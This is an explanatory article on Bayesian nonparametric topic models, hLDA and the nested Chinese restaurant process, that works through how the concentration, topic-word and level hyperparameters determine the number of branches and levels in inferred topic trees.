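# How hyperparameters set the size and depth of topic trees in Bayesian nonparametric models

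## What does it mean to say that the data choose the number of topics?

A topic model is a statistical model that finds recurring themes in a collection of texts without anyone labelling the texts first. A topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary, which means it gives every word a probability and the probabilities add up to one. A genetics topic might give 5 per cent to "gene", 3 per cent to "dna" and almost zero to "goalkeeper". A person chooses the name "genetics" after reading the topic's most probable words.

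Most topic models require the analyst to set the number of topics in advance. Bayesian nonparametric topic models do not, and some of them arrange their topics in a tree with no fixed number of branches or levels. The tree depends on both the text and a handful of numerical settings. Users of these models often say that the data choose the numbers of branches and levels, which tends to hide the question of how far the text outweighs the settings.

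### Documents as mixtures, and a number fixed in advance

The standard flat model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It treats each document as a mixture of topics. An article on the statistics of gene sequencing might take 60 per cent of its words from a genetics topic and 40 per cent from a statistics topic. The model generates each word by tossing a coin weighted 60–40 to pick the topic, then drawing a word using that topic's word probabilities. If the genetics topic gives "gene" a probability of 0.05 and the statistics topic gives it 0.001, the chance that any one word of the article is "gene" is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.001, or about 3 per cent. The model is useful, even though people don't write this way, because a program can start with the finished documents and look for the topics and proportions that would make them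 probable.

The list of proportions has one entry per topic, so the analyst must choose the number of topics, K, before the program can start. *Model Selection for Topic Models via Spectral Decomposition* (2014) describes that choice as extremely challenging. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, describe the usual remedy, which is to fit several models with different numbers of clusters or factors, score each for its fit to the data with a penalty for complexity, and keep the one with the best score. This is tedious but possible for a flat list of topics, and close to hopeless for a tree, because trees with the same number of topics can branch in different places, which leaves far too many candidates to fit one at a time.

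Sparse autoencoders raise a similar difficulty. Researchers train these networks to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active entries of a learned dictionary. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the size of the dictionary, which the researcher must set before training, from the unknown number of features in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of the small language model GPT-2 and concluded that the choice of size is subjective.

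The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution over everything the analyst does not know (the topics, the proportions, and if necessary the number of topics), written down before looking at the text. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate answer by the probability of the text under that candidate, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior. A hyperparameter is a number that fixes the shape of a prior. The analyst either sets it or gives it a prior of its own.

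So a model with an open number of topics needs a prior that spreads its probability over groupings of every size.

### Seating five documents

Blei, Griffiths and colleagues built such a prior for trees in *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (2003). Blei, Griffiths and Jordan then removed the fixed depth in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (2007). Both papers start from an older and simpler prior on groupings, the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Jim Pitman and Lester Dubins coined the name in the early 1980s, inspired by the seemingly endless seating of San Francisco's Chinese restaurants.

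Customers enter, one at a time, a restaurant with infinitely many tables. The first sits at the first table. When the nth customer arrives, n − 1 people already have seats, and the rule is:

- probability of joining occupied table i = n_i / (γ + n − 1), where n_i is the number of people at that table;
- probability of starting a new table = γ / (γ + n − 1).

The concentration parameter γ is any positive number, and it acts like a phantom party of γ people who always sit at the next empty table. Large tables attract more customers, but a new table never becomes impossible. (Gershman and Blei, like many writers on flat models, call the same parameter α.)

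Here are five customers with γ = 1. The last column holds one possible run of choices.

| Customer | Chance of table A | Chance of table B | Chance of a new table | Seat taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 1 | A (new) |
| 2 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 | A |
| 3 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | B (new) |
| 4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | A |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | B |

Customers 1, 2 and 4 end up at table A, and customers 3 and 5 at table B. The probability of this plan is the product of the choices: 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/60. Gershman and Blei derive a general formula, which in the present notation says that K tables with sizes N_1, …, N_K have probability

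γ^K × (N_1 − 1)! × … × (N_K − 1)! / [γ(γ + 1)(γ + 2) … (γ + N − 1)],

where N is the total number of customers. With γ = 1 and tables of three and two, that gives 2! × 1! / 120, again 1/60. Only the number and the sizes of the tables enter the formula, so the order of arrival makes no difference. Had customers 2 and 3 shared table B and the others table A, the steps would have been 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, with the same product. Statisticians call this property exchangeability. It matters for text because a pile of documents usually has no natural order.

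The formula also shows that the prior favors some seating arrangements over others before any text is observed, and that γ determines which. At γ = 1, all five customers share one table with probability 1/5 and sit at five separate tables with probability 1/120. At γ = 5, those probabilities are 1/126 and about 1/5.

Suppose each customer is a document and each table is a topic, so that for now every document has just one topic. A sixth document arrives, with γ = 1. Before we consider its words, table A has weight 3, table B has weight 2 and a new table has weight 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the document's words at that table. The new table ends up with the largest weight only if the words are more than three times as probable under a new topic as under topic A, and more than twice as probable as under topic B. With γ = 0.1, those thresholds rise to thirty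 and twenty.

The data can still outweigh this seemingly large influence, because the probabilities of several hundred words multiply together and can easily produce ratios in the millions. It is therefore hard to tell from the rule alone whether γ matters much for a real collection.

### From one restaurant to a tree

The nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) runs a separate CRP at every node of a tree. In the accompanying story, a city has infinitely many restaurants, and each table has a card naming another restaurant. Exactly one card in the city refers to each restaurant, except for the root restaurant, where everybody starts. A tourist goes to the root on the first evening and picks a table by the CRP rule. On the second evening, he goes to the restaurant named on that table's card and picks again, based on where earlier visitors to that restaurant sat. His evenings trace a path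 down the tree. After M tourists, the paths form a finite set of branches, and no node has more than M children.

The example in the table above can be extended to a second evening with the same five customers. Tourists 1, 2 and 4 left the root through table A, so they meet in restaurant A, where the counts start again from zero. Suppose tourist 2 joins tourist 1 (probability 1/2) and tourist 4 takes a new table (1/3), while in restaurant B tourist 5 joins tourist 3 (1/2). The resulting three-level tree has one root, two nodes below it and three below those, and its prior probability is 1/60 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/720. The five documents now have six topics between them, one per restaurant.

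Hierarchical latent Dirichlet allocation (hLDA) turns these paths into a model of documents. In the 2007 version the generative process runs as follows.

1. For every node of the infinite tree, draw a topic from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter η. (A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one.) Small values of η favour topics that put most of their probability on a few words.
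2. For each document, draw a path from the root by the nCRP with concentration γ.
3. For the same document, draw the shares of its words that will come from each level of the path. The draw works like breaking a stick: break off a random fraction V_1 for the root, then a fraction V_2 of what remains for the next level, and so on down. Each fraction comes from a Beta(mπ, (1 − m)π) distribution, whose mean is m. The larger π is, the closer the fractions stay to that mean.
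4. For each word of the document, pick a level according to those shares, then draw the word from the topic at that level of the path.

With m = 0.5, a document takes on average half its words from the root topic, a quarter from the level below and an eighth from the next. The 2003 version differs at steps 2 and 3 because the analyst fixes the number of levels, L. Every tourist then stays for L days, and an ordinary Dirichlet distribution over L entries sets each level's share of the words.

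A document in LDA can use any topic, but a document in hLDA can use only the topics on its own path. This restriction produces the hierarchy. Every path passes through the root, so the root topic has to suit all the documents, and it fills up with words such as "the" and "of". A topic further down has to suit only the documents whose paths reach it, so it can be more specialised. When Blei and colleagues fitted the 2007 model to 536 abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, the root topic contained function words, and the second level separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking.

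Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible trees exactly, so the papers use Gibbs sampling, which takes the documents one at a time and redraws each document's path and the level of each of its words, given the current assignments of all the others. The probability of a path depends on the product of two factors. The first is the nCRP prior, which favors branches that already hold many documents and depends on γ. The second is the probability of the document's words given the path, which depends on η. So η affects even the factor one would naturally call the evidence of the text, and longer documents do not simply remove its influence. The tree printed in a paper is usually the most probable state that the sampler visited.

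### The claim and its caveat

Just after giving the seating rule in their 2007 paper, Blei and colleagues write that the CRP "lets the data determine the number of clusters", where clusters are occupied tables. Gershman and Blei similarly say that in Bayesian nonparametric methods generally, the data determine the complexity of the model. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) repeats the idea, crediting the nCRP with helping to infer the appropriate depth of the topic tree. That is imprecise even as a description of the model. In the 2003 version, the analyst sets the depth. In the 2007 version, the nCRP assigns every document an infinitely deep path, and the level shares and the words determine how much of that path the document uses.

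In their 2007 paper, Blei and colleagues write that even with this flexibility, the model makes assumptions about the tree, and the hyperparameters will affect its "size, shape, and character". They name η, m and π as the most influential. (The passage gives 0.5 as an example of a large π and 100 as an example of a large m, but m has to lie between 0 and 1, so the two letters must have been swapped.) A few pages later they say that γ and η together control the size of the inferred tree. In 2003, by contrast, Blei and colleagues had called γ "the only free parameter" of the CRP approach when comparing it with an older method, though they immediately acknowledged that both methods were somewhat sensitive to η.

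The 2007 paper's recommendations follow from this caveat. Someone exploring a collection might try various settings and look for a tree that suits the purpose, while someone who wants good predictions should put priors on the hyperparameters and infer them along with everything else. In the exploratory case, the analyst is choosing among trees, and the paper is open about this.

Its introduction contains a good standard for judging whether the data choose the number of topics. Unsupervised learning needs assumptions, but they should not shape the discovered structure more than the data do.

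### Three readings

Claim and caveat can stand in one paper because "the data determine the number" can mean at least three things.

Saying that the data choose the number of topics can mean that the model imposes no upper limit, which is true by construction. The prior always gives a new branch a weight of γ, so a document can always start one, and in the 2007 version a word can always come from a deeper level. In practice, Blei and colleagues cut their trees off at three levels to make them easier to display. But the lack of a limit doesn't determine how many topics the model will find, because a prior can allow a thousand branches and still make ten overwhelmingly likely.

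Saying that the data choose the number of topics can mean that different collections yield different trees under the same settings. This is a factual claim, and the 2007 paper presents it as a finding based on three sets of journal abstracts. The 536 computer science abstracts gave 25 topics, 1,272 abstracts from *Psychological Review* gave 52, and 12,913 from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* gave 56. According to the text, the hyperparameters were the same in all three cases, but according to the caption under the third tree, the authors set γ lower there to get a tree of reasonable size from a much larger collection. The third collection is ten times the size of the second, and it has nearly the same number of topics partly because of that lower γ. That leaves two collections to compare, and they differ in size as well as in content. Size alone could account for some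 of the gap, since the seating rule opens more tables as more documents arrive, regardless of their content.

Simulations in the 2003 paper make a better case for this reading, because they hold the size of the collection constant. Blei and colleagues generated 210 artificial collections from flat models with between 5 and 25 topics. Each collection had 100 documents of 1,000 words. A flat version of their model recovered the number of topics more successfully than Bayes factors, a standard method that fits each candidate number separately and compares the results. In a companion test on five shapes of three-level tree, with 50 collections for each shape, the sampler found exactly the right tree in 30 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the shape. In these tests, the answer clearly depended on the text. In the flat comparison, however, the experimenters knew the value of η that had generated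 the collections, which analysts of real documents never do.

The phrase can also mean that the number of topics does not depend on the analyst's settings. A newcomer is likely to understand it this way, and it must be true in this sense for anyone to report 52 subtopics as a fact about a field. The 2007 paper does not make this claim, and the caveat about size, shape and character nearly contradicts it. People have still believed it. *On posterior contraction of parameters and interpretability in Bayesian mixture modeling* (2019) describes a misconception, once common among practitioners, that nonparametric models remove the need to determine the number of components because they learn it "automatically".

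Two results in the 2007 paper suggest that the number of topics depends on more than the data. With fixed hyperparameters and three levels, the model produced a tree of 25 topics from the *Journal of the ACM*. For a later comparison with LDA, Blei and colleagues used the same collection but put priors on the hyperparameters and left the depth open. The most probable trees then had about 140 topics, more than five times as many. The hyperparameter settings and the depth limit changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the increase.

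## How do the concentration and topic–word settings control the number of branches?

We can work out what each setting does on its own from the model's equations, but not from the trees of 25 and about 140 topics built from the same computer science abstracts. The concentration parameter γ acts only through the prior on paths, so we can calculate its effect before looking at any words. The topic–word parameter η controls how strongly a document's words count for or against opening a new topic.

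### What γ implies before any text

Take one restaurant with n customers. By the seating rule, customer i starts a new table with probability γ/(γ + i − 1), wherever the earlier customers sat. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of tables:

E[K_n] = γ/γ + γ/(γ + 1) + γ/(γ + 2) + … + γ/(γ + n − 1).

For five customers and γ = 1 the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. (The five customers in the earlier example ended up at two tables.)

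Teh's encyclopedia entry *Dirichlet Process* derives this sum and an approximation to it, γ log(1 + n/γ), where log is the natural logarithm. For 10,000 documents, the exact sum gives about 2 groups at γ = 0.1, 9.8 at γ = 1 and 70 at γ = 10. The approximation gives 1.2, 9.2 and 69. It is poor at γ = 0.1 because it requires γ to be well above zero. This matters because many people set γ below one.

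The expected number of groups grows slowly, by about 2.3γ for each tenfold increase in the number of documents. At γ = 1, ten thousand documents have an expected 9.8 groups, and a million have 14.4. Teh attributes this slow growth to a rich-gets-richer effect, in which large groups attract most new documents, leaving few to start new groups.

Teh also gives the variance of the number of groups. At 10,000 documents, the standard deviation is about 1.0 for γ = 0.1, 2.9 for γ = 1 and 7.7 for γ = 10. The prior with γ = 10 gives almost no probability to there being ten groups, while the prior with γ = 0.1 gives a 38 per cent probability to there being just one.

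### From groups to trees

The second level of a topic tree (the level just below the root) is a single restaurant, so the sum above applies to it. When γ = 1, the sum equals the harmonic number H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

The number of third-level nodes depends on how many documents reach each second-level node, because each second-level node runs its own CRP on those documents. At γ = 1, the expected number of second-level nodes with exactly j documents is 1/j. This is the product of the number of ways to pick j of the n documents, n!/(j!(n − j)!), and the probability that a given set of j documents forms a table by itself, which the seating formula gives as (j − 1)!(n − j)!/n!.

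A group of j documents has an expected H_j children. The expected number of third-level nodes is therefore

H_1/1 + H_2/2 + … + H_n/n = (H_n² + H_n⁽²⁾)/2,

where H_n⁽²⁾ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². For 10,000 documents this is about 49. Repeating the step for a fourth level gives (H_n³ + 3H_nH_n⁽²⁾ + 2H_n⁽³⁾)/6, with H_n⁽³⁾ the sum of 1/i³, or about 165. A three-level tree thus has an expected 60 nodes, counting the root, and a four-level tree has 224. One extra level almost quadruples the tree with no change to γ and no reference to the text. (How the model arrives at a number of levels is the subject of the next section.)

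For other values of γ the sum has no such neat form, but it is easy to evaluate numerically. These are direct calculations from the prior for 10,000 documents, not results of an experiment:

| γ | Second-level nodes | Third-level nodes | Whole three-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 49 | 60 |
| 10 | 70 | 1,080 | 1,150 |

A hundredfold change in γ changes the expected number of second-level nodes 35-fold and the expected size of the whole tree about 180-fold. The effect compounds because γ affects branching at every node.

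Probabilists have studied the same counts as nested occupancy schemes, in which balls fall into boxes inside boxes. Gnedin and Iksanov (2018), in *On nested infinite occupancy scheme in random environment*, proved a limit theorem for the number of occupied boxes. Buraczewski, Dovgay and Iksanov (2020), in *On intermediate levels of nested occupancy scheme in random environment generated by stick-breaking I*, state that in the case that corresponds to γ = 1, the number of nodes j steps below the root is centred on (log n)^j / j! for large n. Their theorem for more general stick-breaking implies (γ log n)^j / j! for other values of γ, which would make the third level grow as γ² and the fourth as γ³. At 10,000 documents, the table shows a 22-fold increase on the third level between γ = 1 and γ = 10, rather than the hundredfold increase the formula implies, because a small group soon runs out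 of documents to split.

The theorem also shows that the number of nodes on each level varies widely. At γ = 1 and n = 10,000, the standard deviation is roughly 16 nodes on the third level and 58 on the fourth. The counts on different levels are also correlated, with a limiting correlation of about 0.87 between the second and third levels, because extra branches near the root tend to add nodes on every level below. A prior with γ = 1 is therefore rather vague about the size of the tree, though less vague than the model's open number of topics might suggest.

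With three levels and γ = 1, the prior expectation is 32 nodes for the 536 computer science abstracts that Blei and colleagues analysed, and 39 for their 1,272 psychology abstracts. The fitted trees they published had 25 and 52 nodes. I would not read much into this rough agreement, since the words can easily overwhelm the prior, as the next calculation shows. Their third collection is more informative. Its 12,913 abstracts have an expected 62 nodes at γ = 1, which is a manageable number, yet they thought it necessary to lower γ. That suggests the words supported many more branches than the prior alone would produce.

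### How the words enter

Given the level of every word, the Gibbs sampler of Blei and colleagues redraws a document's path with this formula:

P(path | everything else) ∝ P(path | other documents' paths, γ) × P(this document's words | path, other documents' words, η).

The candidates are all the existing paths plus one new path starting at each internal node. In the earlier example, five tourists produced a three-level tree with three leaves and three internal nodes (the root, A and B), so a sixth tourist has six options. With γ = 1, he opens a new branch at the root with probability 1/6, under A with probability 3/6 × 1/4 = 1/8, and under B with probability 2/6 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total probability that the tree grows is about 40 per cent. γ only sets the prior odds of opening a new branch at a node, which are γ to n_i against an existing branch with n_i documents.

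The words' factor looks forbidding in the paper, where it is a ratio of gamma functions, but it amounts to a simple procedure. Go through the document's tokens at a given level one at a time (a token is a single occurrence of a word). The probability that the next token is word w is

(occurrences of w in the topic so far + η) / (all tokens in the topic so far + Vη),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, and "so far" includes the tokens of this document that have already gone in. Multiply these fractions over all the tokens and all the levels of the path. Statisticians call the result a Dirichlet-multinomial probability.

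In this formula, η acts like η imaginary occurrences of every word in the vocabulary, added to each topic before it receives any real ones. A new topic therefore starts with Vη imaginary tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. With V = 1,000 and η = 1, it starts with 1,000 imaginary tokens spread evenly over the vocabulary, and ten real ones barely change its word distribution. With η = 0.01, it starts with only ten, so a few real tokens soon dominate. Because the total depends on V, η = 1 would mean far more smoothing on a newspaper corpus with 100,000 terms than on the computer science abstracts, which had 1,539.

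### A worked comparison

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words and an existing topic holds 10,000 tokens, 100 of which are the word w. A new document has ten tokens to place at this level, all of them w. It can join the existing topic or open a new one, and its remaining words fit either path equally well. The figures that follow are illustrative calculations from the formula above, not published results.

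At η = 0.01, the existing topic gives the ten tokens a probability of

(100.01 × 101.01 × … × 109.01) / (10,010 × 10,011 × … × 10,019),

and a new topic gives them

(0.01 × 1.01 × … × 9.01) / (10 × 11 × … × 19).

The second number is about 7 × 10¹¹ times the first, so the new topic is favored. Its advantage falls to about 22,000 to 1 at η = 0.1, but the existing topic is favored by 17 to 1 at η = 0.5 and by about 1,900 to 1 at η = 1.

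The reversal occurs because a smaller η makes the probability of w under the new topic rise faster with each occurrence. For the first occurrence, that probability is 1 in 1,000 whatever η is, compared with about 1 in 100 under the existing topic, so the existing topic always starts ahead. At η = 0.01, the probability under the new topic rises to 9 per cent for the second occurrence, 17 per cent for the third and 47 per cent for the tenth, while under the existing topic it stays near 1 per cent. At η = 1, the probability under the new topic only reaches 1 per cent by the tenth occurrence, so the combined probability of all ten is still higher under the existing topic.

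If the existing branch holds 100 documents, the prior odds of a new branch are 1 to 1,000 at γ = 0.1 and 1 to 10 at γ = 10, a hundredfold difference. Changing η from 0.01 to 1 shifts the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. In this example, for any γ between 0.1 and 10, the document opens a new branch at η = 0.01 and joins the existing one at η = 1, by a wide margin each time. At η = 0.01, the two outcomes would be equally likely only if γ were about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

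I used an extreme document, one word repeated ten times, because it makes the mechanism easy to see. The next table varies the number of repetitions. As before, each word in the table occurs 100 times in the existing topic.

| The document's ten tokens | Odds from the words at η = 0.01 | Odds from the words at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One word, ten times | 7 × 10¹¹ to 1 for a new topic | 1,900 to 1 for the existing topic |
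| Five words, twice each | 33 to 1 for the existing topic | 1.5 × 10⁸ to 1 for the existing topic |
| Ten words, once each | 3 × 10¹¹ to 1 for the existing topic | 4 × 10⁹ to 1 for the existing topic |

In the bottom row, the document spreads its tokens over ten words that the existing topic already uses. A small η makes a new topic less likely here because it favours topics concentrated on a few words. So the usual rule that a smaller η gives more topics holds only because real documents repeat their distinctive words and use some words that the existing topics lack.

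The first occurrence of a word that the existing topic has never contained multiplies the odds of a new topic by 1 + 10,000/(Vη), which is 1,001 at η = 0.01 and 11 at η = 1. At η = 0.01, two such words multiply the odds by about a million.

Blei and colleagues print part of a real abstract, by Goldberg and Tarjan on the maximum-flow problem, and mark the level of each word. About a dozen tokens in the excerpt are at the deepest of three levels, with "flow", "network" and "original" appearing twice each and the rest once. This excerpt is closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one, and in the middle row changing η still shifts the odds about 4 million-fold.

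This fits the remark by Blei and colleagues that η and the level parameters, m and π, have the most influence on the tree. They explain that sparser topics each account for fewer words, so the posterior needs more topics to describe the collection. The level parameters matter because they affect how many of a document's tokens land on each level, and therefore how many fractions there are to multiply. But Blei and colleagues also say that γ and η together control the size of the tree, and the calculation above covers only one decision about one document. It can't show how the size of a complete tree responds after the sampler has moved every document many times.

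The paper's settings suggest that η needed more adjustment than γ. For the simulated collections, the paper uses η = 0.005. For the abstracts, it uses 2.0 at the root, 1.0 at the second level and 0.5 at the third, so that general topics could cover many words and specialised topics fewer. The largest η is 400 times the smallest, while γ stays at 1 for the simulations and the two smaller collections of abstracts.

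### When γ still matters

η outweighs γ only when a level has enough words. In the first example, with η = 0.01 and a document that repeats w, the odds are 10 to 1 for the existing topic with one token, about even with two, and 15 to 1 for the new topic with three. The odds for the new topic rise to about 9,300 to 1 with five tokens and 7 × 10¹¹ to 1 with ten. A hundredfold change in γ therefore matters more than the evidence from the words when a level has only two or three tokens. Such a change could also reverse the odds of 33 to 1 in the middle row of the table, even though that row uses ten tokens.

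According to seminar notes in *Bayesian Nonparametrics I* (Tang, 2016), David Blei said that in a flat mixture of bell curves, the width of the curves affects the number of clusters much more than the concentration parameter does. Narrow curves can each capture only a few points, so the model needs many of them. The width plays the same role in that mixture as η does in a topic model. When someone asked whether to rescale the concentration for larger datasets, Blei said this wasn't really necessary because "the likelihood term dominates".

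But Blei added that the concentration matters much more in hierarchical models, because each component has less data. He also warned that with little data, a small concentration will push the posterior towards just one or two clusters. These were classroom remarks, and the notes include no experiment to support them, but they are consistent with the fact that a node far down a topic tree receives few documents, each of which may contribute only a handful of tokens.

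In a large corpus of long documents, ordinary values of γ have almost no effect on which path a given document takes, because differences in the probability of its words are much larger. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*, built a much faster sampler for hLDA and ran it on collections of up to 131 million documents. They observed that the sampling of paths is almost deterministic, because the log-probability of a document's words can differ by hundreds from one path to another. A difference of 100 is a factor of about 10⁴³, whereas raising γ from 0.1 to 10 adds only 4.6 to the log weight of a new branch.

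Chen and colleagues used γ to control the size of the tree. They tuned it to keep the number of topics around 300 in a comparison of running times and around 500 in another test. For one run on 3,000 *New York Times* articles, they set γ to 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small value makes sense as a penalty on new branches, because it subtracts 92 from the log-probability of each one, which is on the same scale as the differences between paths. It would not make sense as a statement of belief, since the prior would then put all the articles on a single path with near certainty.

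Thus γ can control the size of the tree if the analyst varies it across dozens of orders of magnitude. The formula for the expected number of groups is then of little use for predicting the size of the fitted tree. When an analyst tunes γ until the tree has 500 topics, the analyst has chosen that number rather than inferred it from the data.

### Why the trees have so many tiny topics

The prior also produces topics of very different sizes. At γ = 1, the expected number of groups with exactly j documents is 1/j. Among 10,000 documents, about three of the 9.8 expected second-level groups therefore hold ten documents or fewer, and there is a 69 per cent chance that one group holds more than half of the collection. Network scientists call this pattern preferential attachment.

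Nesting increases the number of very small nodes. When γ = 1, a node's expected number of children with j documents is 1/j, so every node has on average exactly one single-document child, however many documents the node itself has. Of the 49 expected third-level nodes, about 10 hold a single document and about 25 hold no more than ten. On the fourth level, 49 of the expected 165 nodes hold just one. Larger values of γ produce more of these small nodes, since a large node has about γ single-document children.

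Blei and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately, partly because the CRP's exchangeability makes computation feasible. They also considered its clustering a reasonable starting point for a topic hierarchy, but they did not argue that the subjects of scientific papers follow such a distribution of sizes.

In *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, Eshima and Mochihashi (2023) treat the small topics as a defect. They analyse a close relative of the nCRP, the tree-structured stick-breaking process, in which each word, rather than each document, picks a node. Both priors divide a node among its children in the same way, using the same γ at every level. Eshima and Mochihashi estimate that the typical share of the stick after ℓ divisions is about 1/(2γ + 1)^ℓ. With γ = 1, that is 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27. With γ = 10, it is 1/441 after two divisions. They call the result fragmentation,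 meaning many topics with few words each and overlapping themes.

In their examples from BBC news articles, four of the third-level topics that the nCRP model found begin with the word "film". One continues with "indian", "star" and "india", another with "harry" and "potter", and a third with "dvd" and "effect". A person sorting the articles would probably put all four topics under cinema.

In the same comparison, with a software package's default settings and three levels, the nCRP model produced 517 topics from the BBC collection of 2,225 articles and 2,108 from a collection of 18,828 newsgroup posts. The paper's new model produced 38 and 27 topics, respectively. It multiplies γ at each node by that node's share of the stick, so smaller topics are less likely to split. With γ = 1, the typical shares become 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The comparison does not isolate the effect of this change, because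 the new model also lets each document use many branches and estimates its own hyperparameters. I think the paper's theoretical argument is stronger than this evidence.

The prior makes tiny topics unsurprising, but a small η also encourages them. When η is small, a document that repeats a few unusual words will favour a new topic even if γ is minute, as the worked example showed, and that topic may never attract a second document.

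Small topics can make up very little of the collection, however. In the *New York Times* run with about 500 topics, Chen and colleagues found that 427 topics with at least 64 documents each covered 99.7 per cent of the 293,000 articles. The remaining 70 or so topics, about a seventh of the total, accounted for almost none of the text.

This makes the number of topics depend on the minimum size for counting a topic, which is chosen outside the model. When Eshima and Mochihashi allowed their own model more than three levels on the newsgroup posts, it found 203 topics, but only 67 of them had 100 words or more.

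## What sets the number of levels?

Eshima and Mochihashi's tree for the newsgroup posts grew much larger when they allowed it more than three levels, so the number of levels affects a tree's size as well as its shape. The analyst fixes that number in some models, while in others the prior leaves it open but a setting still controls how readily words move down the tree.

### Three levels by decision

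In the abstract of their 2003 paper, Blei and colleagues said their model allowed arbitrarily large branching factors, but they did not say the same about depth. By 2007 they wanted a model with no maximum depth, yet every tree they printed has three levels, including the trees for simulated collections. They left the depth open only in their comparison with LDA, where they reported the number of topics but not the number of levels.

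One reason to stop at three levels is ease of display. *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) gives a computational reason. The number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, which makes deeper levels hard to learn, so people who use the nCRP typically stop at three. Since the root mostly collects function words, a three-level tree has only two levels of subject matter.

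A cutoff also enlarges the last remaining level, which receives all the words that would have gone deeper. At m = 0.5, a cutoff at three levels doubles the third level's expected share from 1/8 to 1/4. At m = 0.25, with the same cutoff, the expected shares of the three levels are 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16, so the bottom topic accounts for more than half of an average document. That topic can easily mix material that a tree without a cutoff would spread over several levels.

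### How m and π set an open depth

Without a cutoff, the depth of a document depends on how quickly its stick runs out. On average, each level leaves a fraction 1 − m of what reaches it. The fractions are independent, so the expected share of words below level ℓ is

(1 − m)^ℓ.

At m = 0.5, the expected share of a document's words below the third level is 12.5 per cent, and the share below the tenth is 0.1 per cent. At m = 0.25, these shares are 42 per cent and 5.6 per cent.

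The stick never runs out completely, so the number of levels a document uses also depends on its length. If π is large, every fraction is close to m, and a document of N words has about N(1 − m)^ℓ words below level ℓ. That number falls to one when

ℓ = log N / log(1/(1 − m)).

The 536 computer science abstracts contain about 68,000 words, or 127 each. For a document of that length, the formula gives about 7 levels at m = 0.5 and about 17 at m = 0.25. (Paisley and colleagues put the average for the same collection at 45 words, which would give 5.5 and 13.)

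The formula is only a rough guide, and it ignores π. The next table gives the expected deepest level more exactly, calculated from the prior for a 127-word document before its words have any influence.

| m | π | Expected share below level 3 | Expected deepest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 12.5% | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12.5% | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 42% | 19 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 42% | 13 |

A small π makes the typical document shallower, even though the expected shares stay the same. At m = 0.5 and π = 1, the fractions tend to be close to 0 or close to 1. A single fraction close to 1 uses up nearly all of the remaining stick, leaving little for deeper levels whatever their fractions are.

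The deepest levels contain very little text. At m = 0.5 and π = 100, a 127-word document has about 64 words at the root, then 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 on the levels below. Its deepest word may be on the seventh or eighth level, but the first three levels hold seven eighths of the document. A tree could therefore be reported as having eight levels because of only a few words.

The depth of a tree depends on the deepest word in the collection, so the number of levels, like the number of branches, grows with more text of any kind. For 68,000 words and π = 100, the deepest word under the prior is at about level 17 when m = 0.5 and level 41 when m = 0.25. For the 2.3 million words of abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the tree would be about five levels deeper at m = 0.5.

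The preprint of the 2007 paper contains three errors that could mislead anyone trying to reproduce these settings. Besides the swapped examples of a large m and a large π, it gives the settings for the journal abstracts as "m=100 and m=0.5", where the first m should be π. Its formula for sampling levels also swaps m and 1 − m. This makes no difference at m = 0.5, but at m = 0.25 a program that followed the formula would give each level three quarters of the remaining stick instead of one quarter. With π = 100, this would reduce the expected deepest level of a 127-word document from 19 to about 4. The 2010 version in the *Journal of the ACM* corrects all three errors.

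### What the words can change

The Gibbs sampler redraws the level of one word at a time. The weight of each level is the share that the document is expected to give it, multiplied by the probability of the word under the topic there. The expected share depends on where the document's other words are. Of the words that reach level k, the fraction expected to stop there is

(mπ + words at level k) / (π + words at level k or deeper).

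So π acts like a number of imaginary words that reach each level, and m is the fraction of them that stop there. Blei and colleagues used π = 100 for documents with about 127 real words. If 100 of a document's other 126 words are at the root, the actual fraction there is 79 per cent, but the formula gives 66 per cent because the prior pulls it towards one half.

The prior has more influence at deeper levels. At a level that only 16 words reach, 100 of the 116 words in the formula's denominator are imaginary. Adding documents to the collection doesn't reduce that share, because each document has its own fractions. Paisley and colleagues likewise say that the document-level settings in their model have more influence than the others, because each document supplies only its own words as evidence.

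The other factor, the probability of the word, can still lead a document to use deeper levels. Suppose that the vocabulary has 1,000 words, that a document uses three levels in the shares the prior expects, and that no document has yet used the path below them. An empty topic gives every word a probability of 1 in 1,000. If all three existing topics give a particular word a probability of only 1 in 10,000, that word moves to a deeper level with a probability of 59 per cent at m = 0.5 and 88 per cent at m = 0.25. If they give it 1 in 100, the probabilities of moving fall to 1.4 and 6.8 per cent.

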